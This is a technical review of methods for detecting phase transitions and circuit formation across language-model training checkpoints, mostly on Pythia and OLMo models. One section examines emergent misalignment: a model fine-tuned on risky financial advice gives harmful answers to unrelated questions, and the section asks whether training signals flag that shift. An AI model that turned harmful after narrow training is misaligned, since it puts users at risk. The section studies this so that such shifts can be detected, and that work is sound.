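BERT's attention structure is one part of a skill, but Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed whole circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. They chose four skills that researchers had already analyzed in other models. One is completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other three are choosing a later year, a pronoun of the right gender, and a verb that agrees with its subject.

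At each of 154 checkpoints, an automatic method scored every connection in the model by estimating from gradients how much corrupting it would hurt performance. A search then looked for the smallest set of connections, called a circuit, that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance. Circuits from early checkpoints mean little because the model can't yet do the task.

The circuits' parts appeared at similar points in training across models of different sizes. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. The heads that complete the John-and-Mary task by copying the correct name formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance.

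After that, performance held steady while the parts behind it kept changing, so testing only a model's answers would not have revealed the changes. In Pythia 160M, one attention head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for stepping to the next item in a series, as from "Thursday" to "Friday", lost that function as another head gained it.

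Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They worked out the algorithm that the finished Pythia 160M uses for the name task and split it into three steps. Using path patching, they measured how much each step contributed at earlier checkpoints, starting once all the parts were present. The scores were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that produce the answer, with no sharp change when heads swapped functions. The same held in models with up to 2.8 billion weights, for which they used about a third of the checkpoints.

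This finding partly supports triage. If an algorithm stays the same once it has formed, a researcher can interpret it once and skip the long stretch of training that follows. But a detector that responds to individual heads might flag a swap that changes nothing important about the computation. The study also shows how automation weakens the case for a detector, because the search was fast enough to run on every checkpoint and nobody had to choose among them. The researchers did the slow part, working out the full algorithm, for one task at the end of training.

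All four skills are simple enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, with more possible solutions, might give different results. They tested the behavior of the 6.9- and 12-billion-weight models but did not look for circuits in them because of the compute required.

### The order in which skills arrive

Researchers can make hypothesis-driven probing less narrow by testing many skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests models from the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, on 91 tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, making a plural or naming a capital. The other 38 chain simple tasks together, for example by requiring the model to turn "run" into "RUNNING".

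The study dates a skill to the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a fixed threshold, usually 80 percent, and compares the order in which skills appear in different models. Over 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averages 0.81 and is never below 0.64, even for models trained on quite different data. Copying comes first, followed by changes of case and word form, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally a long tail of harder and chained tasks. In 54 of 76 cases, a chained task appears no earlier than either of its parts.

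The agreement depends on how "learned" is defined. If the threshold is instead 80 percent of a model's own best score, the average correlation falls to 0.50. The study's reasonable explanation is that a weak model can pass a relative threshold without being any good at the task. But with fixed thresholds, the study puts every task that a model never learns into a single group at the end of the order. If most of the models fail to learn the same hard tasks, that alone raises the correlation. Part of the 0.81 may therefore reflect which tasks are hard rather than when models learn the rest.

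The study can also predict the learning curve of a chained task from the curves of similar tasks. It measures similarity by comparing the model's average activations on prompts it answers correctly for each task. The predictions explain 68 to 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model. When only simple tasks are available for comparison, the average error grows by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. A set of tests can therefore help estimate the learning curves of skills that nobody tested at every checkpoint. But it can't find a skill nobody has named, and the method needs a model that already gets some answers right, which limits its use as an early warning.

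*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* also reports an order, with word forms before meaning. Pythia models begin to prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book", by about 100 million tokens, but their word vectors begin to settle only well after 1 billion. The comparison is indirect because the study measures word forms by the model's probabilities and meaning by how close a vector is to its own final state. A vector can keep changing long after the model can use the word reasonably well.

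### Wrong strategies on the way to the right one

A model can also get the same score on an accuracy test for different reasons. To address this, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several explanations at once in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They asked models questions like whether France or Brazil is larger. A model that picks the more familiar name will say France, which appears about three times as often as Brazil in OLMo-2's training text. A model might also always pick the first name, always pick the second, or compare the areas.

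A logistic regression fitted at each checkpoint predicted the model's choice from three features: how often each name had appeared so far, the order of the names, and the true values. A feature's importance is how much worse the regression predicts without it. Each question appeared in both orders, so that a preference for a position wouldn't be mistaken for a preference for a country.

Chan and colleagues first trained models with 163 million weights on ordinary text mixed with a little synthetic text that stated correct comparisons. When the synthetic text made up 0.1 percent of the data, the models went through three phases, choosing by frequency, then by position, and finally by the true values. With 0.01 percent they never got past the position phase, and with 1 percent they skipped it. Evening out how often countries appear in the ordinary text made the frequency phase much weaker.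 Because these experiments changed the training data, they are causal evidence about what produces the phases, although selecting text to even out the countries also changes its topics.

The same order appeared in OLMo-2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, each examined at 26 checkpoints. On country area, the two smaller models never progressed beyond choosing by position. The 13-billion-weight model began comparing values at about 1 trillion tokens, and the largest at about 400 billion. In 15 of 18 versions of the task, frequency best predicted the largest model's choices at the earliest checkpoint.

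At one checkpoint, the model had a strong and consistent habit that an accuracy score would not have revealed. After 84 billion tokens, the 32-billion-weight model was asked which of two people was born more recently, with each pair of names given in both orders. It chose the second-named person both times for 72.5 percent of pairs, and was right both times for only 19.5 percent. Always choosing the same position gives the right answer in exactly one of the two orders, so the model's overall accuracy would be about 56 percent, which looks like the score of a model that has barely started to learn.

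The first public checkpoint came too late to show the frequency phase clearly, so Chan and colleagues retrained the smallest OLMo-2 model for 1,000 steps and found that frequency dominated within the first 200 steps on most tasks. Their method depends on guessing the right explanations, and they tried a long list of features before settling on three. The regression describes which answers a model gives but doesn't identify the parts of the model that produce them, and they have no causal evidence for the large models.

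### A date depends on the test

A probe can find information in a model's internals before the model uses it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) compares six model sizes at eight checkpoints and reports that a probe can read internal representations before they have a causal effect on the output. The result from He and colleagues on singular and plural subjects in Pythia 6.9B fits this pattern. A probe, a behavioral test and an ablation may therefore give three different dates for the same skill, all of them correct, because they measure different things.

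*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) warns that a probe's curve can be invalid if the behavior under study determines which examples are probed. Suppose a researcher probes only the questions that the model gets right at each checkpoint. Early in training those may be just the easy ones, so a change in the curve could come entirely from the change in questions. The researcher can't detect this from the curve alone and has to rule it out when designing the test.

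### Has anyone run both?

No published study seems to have run the two strategies separately on one training run and counted what each found. Several come close.

Hoogland and colleagues computed an LLC curve and ran tests for known structures on the same small language model, but they used the tests to explain the stages. *Crosscoding Through Time* uses both kinds of signal to choose its checkpoints. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, Pythia 1B's grammar accuracy rose from about 50 to over 90 percent, and the similarity between activations at different checkpoints changed markedly. The study doesn't test whether either signal alone would have been enough to choose the checkpoints.

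Ji and colleagues made the most careful comparison, at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia 1B. They used interventions alone to find a circuit of 26 components, out of 144, that helps the model close nested brackets. Separately, they measured how sharply the loss curves around each component. When the effect of ablating a component changed between neighboring checkpoints, the curvature tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. But pairing each component's curvature with the typical ablation curve for the whole model gave a correlation of 0.50. Most of the agreement therefore comes from a trend that all the components share, so it does little to help find the circuit.

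A count of tightly constrained directions, which is conceptually closer to the LLC, was more specific to individual components. It followed changes in the ablation effect fairly well outside the circuit, at 0.47, but hardly at all inside it, at 0.09. Ji and colleagues suggest that a circuit component grows in strength along directions that the loss already constrains, so the count doesn't change. One looser estimate, from a sampler that moves the weights far enough to change the model's predictions, did track the model's learning of how far back the open bracket was, at 0.46.

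This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to find circuits from geometry, but the test is hard. Pythia 1B learns the skill gradually and only partly, reaching about 60 percent accuracy, so there may have been no distinct event to detect. A correlation between curves also doesn't show what a researcher with only one of them would have found.

Public checkpoints would allow a rough count of how many of the 91 skills have dates inside a detector's flagged intervals, but the existing data are too coarse. He and colleagues flagged a window in Pythia that ends at about 3.4 billion tokens, while the skill study's checkpoints are roughly 20 billion apart, so the whole window would fall between two of them. The count would also understate the value of detectors, whose main attraction is finding things that aren't on the list. The multigram circuit that Wang and colleagues found with the help of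 refined LLCs is the best example, and none of the 91 tasks would have revealed it.

Testing for chosen skills takes less compute than estimating the LLC. The 91 tasks contain roughly 17,000 short questions, which a model only has to answer. Hoogland and colleagues' main LLC estimate for their small language model used 400,000 sequences at each checkpoint and required a gradient calculation for every batch. Writing the tests takes more human work than running a detector, but a test of plurals works on any English model, while the five frequencies in the addition network describe only that network.

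| | Detector first | Chosen skills first |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge needed | Little for a whole-model curve beyond suitable settings, but a good deal to interpret what it flags | A named skill and a valid test; for a progress measure, the finished mechanism |
| Cost per checkpoint | Almost nothing for the sum of squared weights; 400,000 sequences with gradients for the LLC of a small language model | About 17,000 short questions for 91 skills; more for an automatic circuit search, which needs several forward and backward passes for each task |
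| Kinds of change missed | Small or opposite changes that cancel in a total, and structures that come and go within a stage | Anything nobody thought to test, and internal changes that leave the chosen scores alone |
| Strength of causal evidence | None from the detector itself; some from later changes to the training data of small models | Strong where researchers altered the structure in BERT or the data of 163-million-weight models; path patching up to 2.8 billion weights; only correlations at 32 billion |
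| Largest model tested | 7 billion weights for a scan through training; Ji and colleagues cite related estimates on a 9-billion-weight model | 32 billion weights |

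## Whether detectors agree, and what they miss

A detector can raise a false alarm by flagging an interval in which nothing important changed, or miss an important change by leaving it outside every flagged interval. False alarms waste researchers' time, and misses can leave a dangerous change unexamined, so anyone relying on a detector would want to know how often it makes each mistake.

Calculating a detector's false-alarm rate or miss rate requires a list of the changes that really happened. Suppose a detector flags ten intervals, and researchers find an important change in seven of them. The other three may be false alarms, or the researchers may have lacked the right test, as with stage LM5 in the small language model. The miss rate is even harder to know because it depends on how many important changes the run contained. If there were eight, the detector missed one, but if there were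 70, it missed 63.

The list also has to be made independently of the detector, because studying only the flagged intervals can't reveal what the detector missed. A list made by probing includes only the skills that someone thought to test. Without a better list, we can't tell which detector is wrong when two disagree, as the LLC and the Hessian do in the regression transformer.

Even without a list of the real changes, two detectors can be used to estimate roughly how many there are. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one detector finds $a$ real changes, another finds $b$, and $c$ of these are the same, the total is roughly $ab/c$. For example, if $a = 10$, $b = 8$ and $c = 4$, the estimate is 20, so the first detector misses about half of the changes. This assumes that the detectors find changes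 independently. Two detectors that both respond to growing weights will overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. Agreement is therefore most informative between detectors that measure very different things.

### The LLC across many random seeds

A control run, in which the change of interest should not happen, is another partial substitute for a list. An informal 2026 test of the LLC included one. The researcher trained toy networks that compress several inputs into two hidden dimensions, like those in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and looked for a jump in effective rank, which measures how evenly a network uses its dimensions. In a run that shows the jump clearly, effective rank stays near 1.81 for a while and then rises to 2.00.

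Only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings followed this pattern. In the runs with a clean jump, the LLC was consistently higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. This comparison is useful because nobody made one for the stages in the small language model. But the networks had begun to represent individual inputs at about step 700, well before the jump, and the LLC responded to the jump instead, which is a miss for anyone who wants to know when features first appear.

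The control lowered the sparsity, which is the chance that an input is zero, from the usual 0.7 to 0.3. At 0.3 the network keeps two of its inputs, and the effective rank never jumps. Yet the LLC drifted about three times as much as it did at 0.7. The researcher concluded that drift in the LLC is not a reliable sign that a circuit is forming.

That seems right, but the threefold difference is weak evidence for it. Neubauer and Assis trained about 4,000 similar networks, using 200 random seeds for each combination of sparsity and starting arrangement. They warn against comparing LLC estimates across sparsities. In networks that all started from the same hexagon, the estimates already differed by sparsity after 13 of 20,000 epochs, so some of the extra drift may come from the data rather than from what the networks learned. Hoogland and colleagues also place boundaries at plateaus, regardless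 of how far the curve drifts between them. A better test of their method would count the boundaries it places in runs without a transition.

The LLC has done better on grokking. Cullen and colleagues also found that its curve is related to how severe the grokking is under different training settings.

### Hidden states of a training run

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a statistical model of a sequence that switches between a few unobserved states, each of which tends to produce particular measurements. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, used one to divide training runs:

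1. At each checkpoint, compute 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and the spread of each matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its inputs).
2. Rescale each statistic so that no single one dominates.
3. Fit HMMs with different numbers of states to runs from many random seeds, and choose the number using a score that penalizes extra states.
4. Label each checkpoint with its most likely state. A change of label marks a possible transition.

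The method needs no list of skills and takes far less compute than sampling for the LLC. Hu and colleagues tried it on 40 runs of the network from Nanda and colleagues' study of modular addition. The runs took different routes through the states, and the time each run spent in each state accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how long it took to generalize. In the fastest runs, the weights shrank moderately just after the network memorized the training examples, while in slower runs they shrank less or more. When they restored a normalization layer and used smaller batches, the network learned about 30 times faster and every run took the same route. Memorization and generalization still fell in different states.

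Image classification is a rough control, because training on CIFAR-100, a standard set of labelled pictures, was smooth and hardly depended on the random seed. The HMM still divided it into five states. All 40 runs passed through them in the same order, and each transition mostly meant that the weights had become more spread out. An HMM with more than one state has to place boundaries somewhere, even when training changes steadily. When Hu and colleagues gave it only the overall size of the weights, the preferred number of states rose from five to ten. These boundaries seem to divide gradual change into segments rather than mark distinct events in training.

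The same method can detect differences that the loss doesn't show. In five training runs of BERT, the average weight fell at first in two runs and rose in the other three, then reached about the same value in all five. The HMM assigned the two groups different states, although their losses fell at roughly the same rate. Hu and colleagues suggest that the two routes may lead to different behavior in some settings, but they did not test this, so it is unclear whether the difference matters.

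*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) came closer to testing whether such states reflect what a model is learning. Elgaar and Amiri trained Pythia models on the same text in different orders. Sorting by word frequency, for example, put more computer code early and more general web text late. When they fitted a single HMM to the runs from all the orders, the models went through the same sequence of states, and the order of the text mainly changed how long they spent in each state.

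The states may mostly describe how weights grow and spread during any long run. If so, a change of state is weak evidence of which skills have just formed. It is also possible that models learn broadly the same things in the same order whichever data comes first, but this explanation is more complicated.

### Gaps in the updates and changes in the outputs

Other detectors look at how the weights are moving. In Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, the signal comes from a short window of successive weight updates, typically 10 to 30. The method stacks the updates as rows of a matrix and computes its singular values, $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, which here measure how much of the movement goes in each of several perpendicular directions. It then finds the position $k$ where the ratio

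$$\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{k+1}}$$

is largest. If the first four values are 90, 70, 39 and 35, the ratios are 1.29, 1.79 and 1.11, so the gap comes after the second direction. Xu's theory is that phase transitions happen when this gap opens or closes.

Xu reports that changes in the gap preceded grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay, and in only 1 of 24 without it. Networks on tasks like these usually need weight decay to grok, so the second group probably served as a control, which few other detector studies have. The evidence is weaker for language models. The theory assumes a ratio much greater than 1, but the largest ratio in GPT-2 with 124 million weights is about 1.12. With a ratio that small, a small fluctuation could move the gap to another position. The position also depends on the training algorithm. In one 51-million-weight model, the gap came after the second direction with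 AdamW, a common optimizer, and after the first with Muon, another optimizer.

A detector can also use only the text a model generates, without its weights. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) adapted a method that physicists use to find phase transitions without choosing a quantity to track. They take a few checkpoints on either side of a candidate training step and measure how well an ideal observer could tell which side a piece of generated text came from. The score ranges from 0, when the two sides are indistinguishable, to 1, when the observer is always right. They identify transitions by peaks in this score.

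When applied to Pythia, the method detected changes in output that appeared across many prompts and could coincide with rapid changes in the weights. However, the transition times also varied by prompt. The method requires no list of skills, but the transition times it gives depend partly on which prompts someone chooses.

Another experiment by Arnold and colleagues shows how a real change can still be a false alarm. They prompted finished models with a single whole number and varied the number. Every Pythia model's output changed sharply between 2020 and 2021, probably because Pythia's tokenizer encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 upwards as two. The detector correctly found a change, but that explanation has nothing to do with what the model knows about those years.

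### Do the signals mark the same steps?

Pythia is the best model suite for comparing when different detectors date changes, because several groups have studied its public checkpoints. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) fitted five-state HMMs to Pythia models of five sizes, each trained from ten random seeds. The table lists the HMMs' average transition steps beside signals from other studies.

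| Signal | Pythia models | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Combined changes in the output weights (He and colleagues) | Three sizes | 512–1,600 |
| Features in a crosscoder (Ge and colleagues) | 160M and 6.9B | Most begin to form around 1,000 |
| Influence among repeated sequences (Lee and colleagues) | 14M | Begins to change around 128, grows until about 30,000 |
| HMM transitions (van der Wal and colleagues) | 14M | 5,000; 38,000; 72,000; 108,000 |
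| HMM transitions (van der Wal and colleagues) | 160M | 2,000; 18,000; 61,000; 100,000 |
| Known circuits (Tigges and colleagues) | 70M–2.8B | Mostly 1,000–5,000 |

Several signals show large changes between about steps 500 and 5,000, which is also when known circuits form. This agreement is encouraging, but the learning-rate schedule may explain part of it. Pythia's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, rises during a warm-up period and then declines. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the models' internal representations change fastest around step 2,000, when the warm-up ends. A detector that responded only to the size of the updates might flag much the same window. Retraining a model with a longer warm-up would show whether the flagged window moves with the end of the warm-up.

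The detectors agree much less after step 5,000. The HMM places three of its four transitions after that point, where the other detectors show no matching events. These transitions may still reflect real changes in the models, since the smaller models' benchmark scores fall between about steps 10,000 and 100,000, probably because their output layers are too limited. But nobody has matched the transitions to particular circuits, and van der Wal and colleagues leave the question open. They also point out that early transitions may be too consistent across seeds to be informative. If every run changes state and forms its induction heads at about the same time, the timing alone can't show whether the two events are connected. Testing for a connection would require delaying one event and checking whether the other shifts too.

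In the 410-million-weight models, the HMM did pick out the two of ten runs that had spikes in the loss and poor final scores. Both went through unusual sequences of states, leaving the normal sequence long before their scores fell behind. This was of limited use as a warning, because van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably.

### Adapter rotations and misaligned behavior

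For safety, the most important test of a detector is whether its flags coincide with harmful changes in behavior. Rao, Gong and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). In emergent misalignment, training a model on narrow bad advice makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They say Turner and others had earlier found a sharp transition into this behavior, with a spike in the gradient norm (the overall size of the loss gradient) and a sudden rotation in the weights.

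Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights, on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also tried the opposite order. They froze the original weights and trained only adapters, which are small sets of added weights. They used either a single minimal adapter or larger adapters throughout the model.

To measure rotation, they compared an adapter's weights $v_t$ at step $t$ with its weights five steps earlier and five steps later:

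$$\cos\theta_t=\frac{(v_{t+5}-v_t)\cdot(v_{t-5}-v_t)}{\lVert v_{t+5}-v_t\rVert\;\lVert v_{t-5}-v_t\rVert}.$$

The value is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line, 0 if they make a right-angled turn, and 1 if they go back the way they came.

During the first phase, this measure spiked at about step 200, but the researchers found no change in misaligned behavior at that point. In later phases it rose and fell repeatedly, regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient norm also had an isolated spike near step 200, which they consider spurious. Its other spikes, at about steps 700 and 1,400, came when the training data switched between risky and safe advice. Someone who knew the training schedule would learn nothing from those later spikes, but they might be useful to someone who didn't know the data had changed.

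These results are a good reason not to use either signal as an alarm for misalignment. Something may still have happened at step 200, because Rao and colleagues scored only every 25th checkpoint, using eight questions, and could have missed a short-lived change or one that affected other kinds of answers. They also compare the rotation in the run with one adapter to behavior in the run with many. They used one base model and mainly one dataset, so the earlier finding could still hold for other models or datasets.

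Even the behavioral changes were less certain than they first appeared. About 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, which then resisted further misalignment. Rao and colleagues later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the realigned model became misaligned again when they retrained it on risky advice. Anyone who had used the first results to evaluate a detector would have been testing it against an artifact of the data.

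### Jumps created by scoring

Behavioral scores can also jump even when the model improves gradually, for example if an answer counts only when ten tokens in a row are right. Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that many reported leaps in ability come from scores like this, which give no credit for partial progress.

A pass mark has a similar effect. Rao and colleagues used another language model to rate each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and counted coherent answers rated below 30 as misaligned. Suppose the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the average falls from 60 to 40, the share of answers below 30 rises from almost nothing to 16 percent, and another fall of 20 points takes it to 84 percent. The share of misaligned answers seems to jump even though the average falls steadily. A good internal measure would show no jump at that point, and a researcher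 might wrongly count this as a miss by the detector.

The objection is weaker against continuous internal measures, such as the size of the weights, their singular values and the LLC. These have no pass/fail threshold, so a sharp change in one of them usually means that something in the network, or in the sampling, really changed quickly. Barez and colleagues recommend checking a reported behavioral transition with continuous measures. They add that it is still unclear which behavioral transitions reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

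Internal detectors don't entirely avoid this problem. To turn a curve into a list of flagged intervals, a researcher has to set a tolerance for plateaus, choose a number of hidden states or decide how high a peak must be. Each of these choices can make gradual change look like a distinct event.

A continuous statistic can also depend on a pass-or-fail judgment made earlier. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million weights to write in the style of Shakespeare one character at a time. They generated text at each checkpoint and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Several measures changed together between about epochs 230 and 250 in runs with five random seeds, although the loss remained smooth. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the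 variety of incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply.

Hong and Hong's main measure is the index of dispersion. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. Randomly scattered events give a value near 1, and more evenly spaced events give a lower value. The index for correct words began near 1 and ended well below it, while the index for incorrect words did the reverse. They interpret this as a reorganization of the model's language, and argue that agreement among continuous measures makes a scoring artifact unlikely.

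But a model that simply made fewer mistakes would produce the same reversal. If each word is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a window has mean $21p$ and variance $21p(1-p)$. The index is then $1-p$ for correct words and $p$ for incorrect ones. As $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the index for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the index for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9, even if the words are no more regularly arranged.

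The agreement between these measures is much weaker evidence than it appears, because they all use the same generated text and most depend on the same labels. A word also counts as correct only if every character is right, so gradual improvement on single characters could make the share of correct words rise steeply. Plotting the probability of each correct character over the same epochs would help show whether the model changed abruptly.

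## Cost and evidence in larger models

Most of the evidence for the LLC as a detector comes from models with a few million weights or fewer. Triage works on a large model only if the scan needs a practical amount of compute, identifies distinct intervals, and saves more work than it takes. There is fairly good evidence that researchers can compute some detectors on models with billions of weights, but much less evidence that the readings identify distinct intervals at that size or that triage would save work.

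### Computing the LLC at billions of weights

In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had scaled LLC estimation and related techniques to models with billions of parameters, and that this had eliminated its main concerns about tractability.

Sampling takes more memory than training, presumably in part because the sampler has to keep a copy of the checkpoint's original weights to compute the pull back towards them. At two bytes per weight, that copy takes 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion weights. Timaeus found that it could meet the memory demand by spreading the data and the model over many processors, as developers already do in training. Its rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it.

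A more serious concern was that larger models might need far more samples. Timaeus reports that the number of samples needed grows much more slowly than model size, which it calls "a remarkable empirical fact", and that a few hundred samples over a handful of chains often give consistent measurements even for large models. If this holds generally, compute estimates extrapolated from small transformers at least don't get the chain length wrong.

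Even short chains can take a lot of compute when run at every checkpoint. Running four chains of 200 steps at each of the 154 public checkpoints of a Pythia model would take 123,200 sampling steps, compared with 143,000 steps in the training run itself. With batches as large as those in training, the scan would use about 86 percent as much compute as training the model. With batches a sixteenth of that size, it would use about 5 percent, which a developer could easily manage, but the estimates would be noisier.

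The remaining difficulty was choosing the sampler's settings, because a grid search over step sizes and pull strengths soon requires too much compute on a large model. Timaeus reports that borrowing techniques from adaptive optimizers such as RMSProp improved the results and made the settings easier to choose.

The published evidence for the review's claim about scaling is weaker than the claim itself. The review cites papers for its results on small models, but its passage on scaling names no model or paper. Hitchcock and Hoogland later published tests of the RMSProp sampler on linear networks with known LLCs and on a small language model. Ji and colleagues found that a pull strong enough to preserve the predictions of Pythia 1B, which has about a billion weights, also dominated the estimate, though they cite related estimates on a model with 9 billion weights.

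Their result is a reason to be careful with the word "consistent". If the pull dominates, every chain stays in the same small region and returns nearly the same number, so their agreement provides no information about the model. A better test would be to repeat the estimates with a weaker and a stronger pull and check that the checkpoints keep the same order.

Timaeus wrote that its work had not yet established whether the techniques would scale to frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters. It planned to scale them to tens of billions of parameters in 2025, and possibly to hundreds of billions.

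### Clusters that persist across model sizes

Published evidence on susceptibilities includes results at slightly more than a billion weights. Gordon and colleagues sorted the susceptibilities of Pythia-14M into 510 clusters and, in January 2026, checked whether the members of each cluster also group together in larger models.

They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 kinds of text, or 780,000 in all, and computed each token's susceptibility for every attention head. They linked each token to the tokens with the most similar values and looked for groups with few links to the outside. The measure is conductance:

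$$\mathrm{conductance}(S)=\frac{\text{link ends in } S \text{ that lead outside } S}{\text{all link ends in } S}.$$

If a group has 1,000 link ends and 200 of them lead outside, its conductance is 0.2. A small random group has a conductance near 1, because almost all of its tokens' neighbors lie outside it.

Many of the clusters are more specific than any skill on a typical list. Pythia-14M separates asterisks used for multiplication from those that mark italics, and it groups "will", "must", "should" and "would" when they follow a subject. About half of the clusters (259 of 510) match a feature that a sparse autoencoder found in Pythia-70M.

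Gordon and colleagues also tested larger models by keeping the clusters fixed and redrawing the links from each model's susceptibilities. Conductance stayed well below 1 in every model, from 31 million to 1.4 billion weights, so tokens clustered together in the smallest model also tend to be close together in models up to a hundred times larger. Random groups are a fairly weak baseline, though. Some clusters contain only occurrences of one token, such as the exponent 2, which might be close together in almost any model. Comparing these clusters with random occurrences of the same token would be a stricter test.

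When Gordon and colleagues searched from scratch for clusters in the larger models, they found fewer, between 241 and 358. It would be odd if larger models had learned fewer patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the count fell because sampling is harder in more dimensions, distances become noisier, and a model that responds to more patterns has blurrier clusters. Any of these would also make it harder to detect changes using susceptibilities.

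More importantly for triage, these models had all finished training. A cluster that persists from 14 million weights to 1.4 billion doesn't show when either model learned the pattern, or whether it learned many patterns at once, so it isn't evidence that changes can be detected during training.

The theory behind the clusters does suggest how to look for changes during training. Gordon and colleagues write the susceptibilities of a token $y$ in a context $x$ as a sum over pairs of patterns in the data,

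$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi,$$

where $\alpha$ is a pattern in contexts, $\beta$ is a pattern in continuations, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant that makes the average zero. The factor $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ depends only on the data and measures how far the pair accounts for $y$ following $x$. The factor $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response, which they expect to be near zero until the model has learned the pattern.

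A researcher could therefore compute the conductance of all 510 groups at every checkpoint and note when each value falls. If many fell together, the researcher would have an interval to examine and a list of patterns associated with it. But the groups would come from a finished model, so the method would miss anything the model learned and later lost.

### Detection on runs above a billion weights

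A few studies have carried out parts of the procedure on models of this size. He and colleagues come closest, but the early peak they found in OLMo 2 7B was not clearly above chance, and they ran their broadest probes on Pythia 160M. They also did interpretive work on large runs by testing the output weights in Pythia 1B and 6.9B, but these narrower tests fall well short of identifying a circuit.

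Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, describe the training of Pythia 1.4B as a phase transition, using a measurement that needs no list of skills. They take a document at one layer of the model and compute two numbers from its tokens' internal vectors. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the document's average vector and the average over other documents, and let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the vectors within the document. Then

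$$u=\frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}C^2}},\qquad d_C=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}C)^2}{\operatorname{tr}C^2}.$$

A larger $u$ makes it easier to tell which document a token came from. The other number, $d_C$, is the effective number of directions in which the vectors vary. If the variances in three directions are 4, 1 and 1, $d_C$ is 36/18, or 2. If all three variances are equal, $d_C$ is 3.

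As a document passes through the layers, these two numbers trace a path. In eight finished models from five families, the paths enter the same small region and stay there. In 156 networks with random weights inside their layers, most paths drift away, towards states where either a document's tokens look nearly alike or documents are hard to tell apart. Near the center of the region, the layers of trained models draw nearby paths together, while random layers push them apart in one direction. The layers of Pythia 1.4B don't draw paths together at first, but start to do so during training.

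This describes how the whole network transforms documents, so it doesn't direct a researcher to a particular circuit or skill. The change also need not be sudden. Suppose each of 24 layers multiplies a document's distance from the center by 1.05 early in training and by 0.95 later. Across all 24 layers, the distance is multiplied by 3.2 early in training and by 0.29 later. The paths have switched from spreading to converging, although each layer's effect has changed by only about a tenth, perhaps gradually. A boundary between untrained and trained behavior is also very coarse for triage, since most of what a researcher would want to find presumably happens after the network stops behaving like a random one.

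### What 154 checkpoints can show

Even a perfect detector can only compare checkpoints that were saved. Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints, at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and at every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. A change that takes 300 steps and one that takes 900 both look like jumps if each falls between two neighboring checkpoints. If two changes fall in the same gap, nobody can tell from the checkpoints which came first.

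The small language model from the LLC studies had a checkpoint every 10 steps. The table shows how many checkpoints each of its stages would have had with Pythia's spacing.

| Stage | Steps | Checkpoints, every 10 steps | Checkpoints, Pythia's spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | About 90 | 11 |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | About 560 | 6 |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | About 200 | 2 |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | About 850 | 9 |
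| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | About 3,300 | 33 |

At Pythia's checkpoint spacing, LM3, which led researchers toward the multigram circuit, would have had only two points, at steps 7,000 and 8,000. That is too few to distinguish a short fall from noise, and smoothing would probably have erased the fall. Even this comparison favors Pythia, because each of its steps covers about 20 times as much text as a step in the small model.

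Pythia's public checkpoints are also sparse in the early period when several detectors show large changes and known circuits form. There is only one between steps 512 and 2,000, at step 1,000.

Temporary structures are even more likely to be missed. After step 1,000, a structure that starts at a random time and lasts 600 steps has a 40 percent chance of appearing and disappearing between checkpoints.

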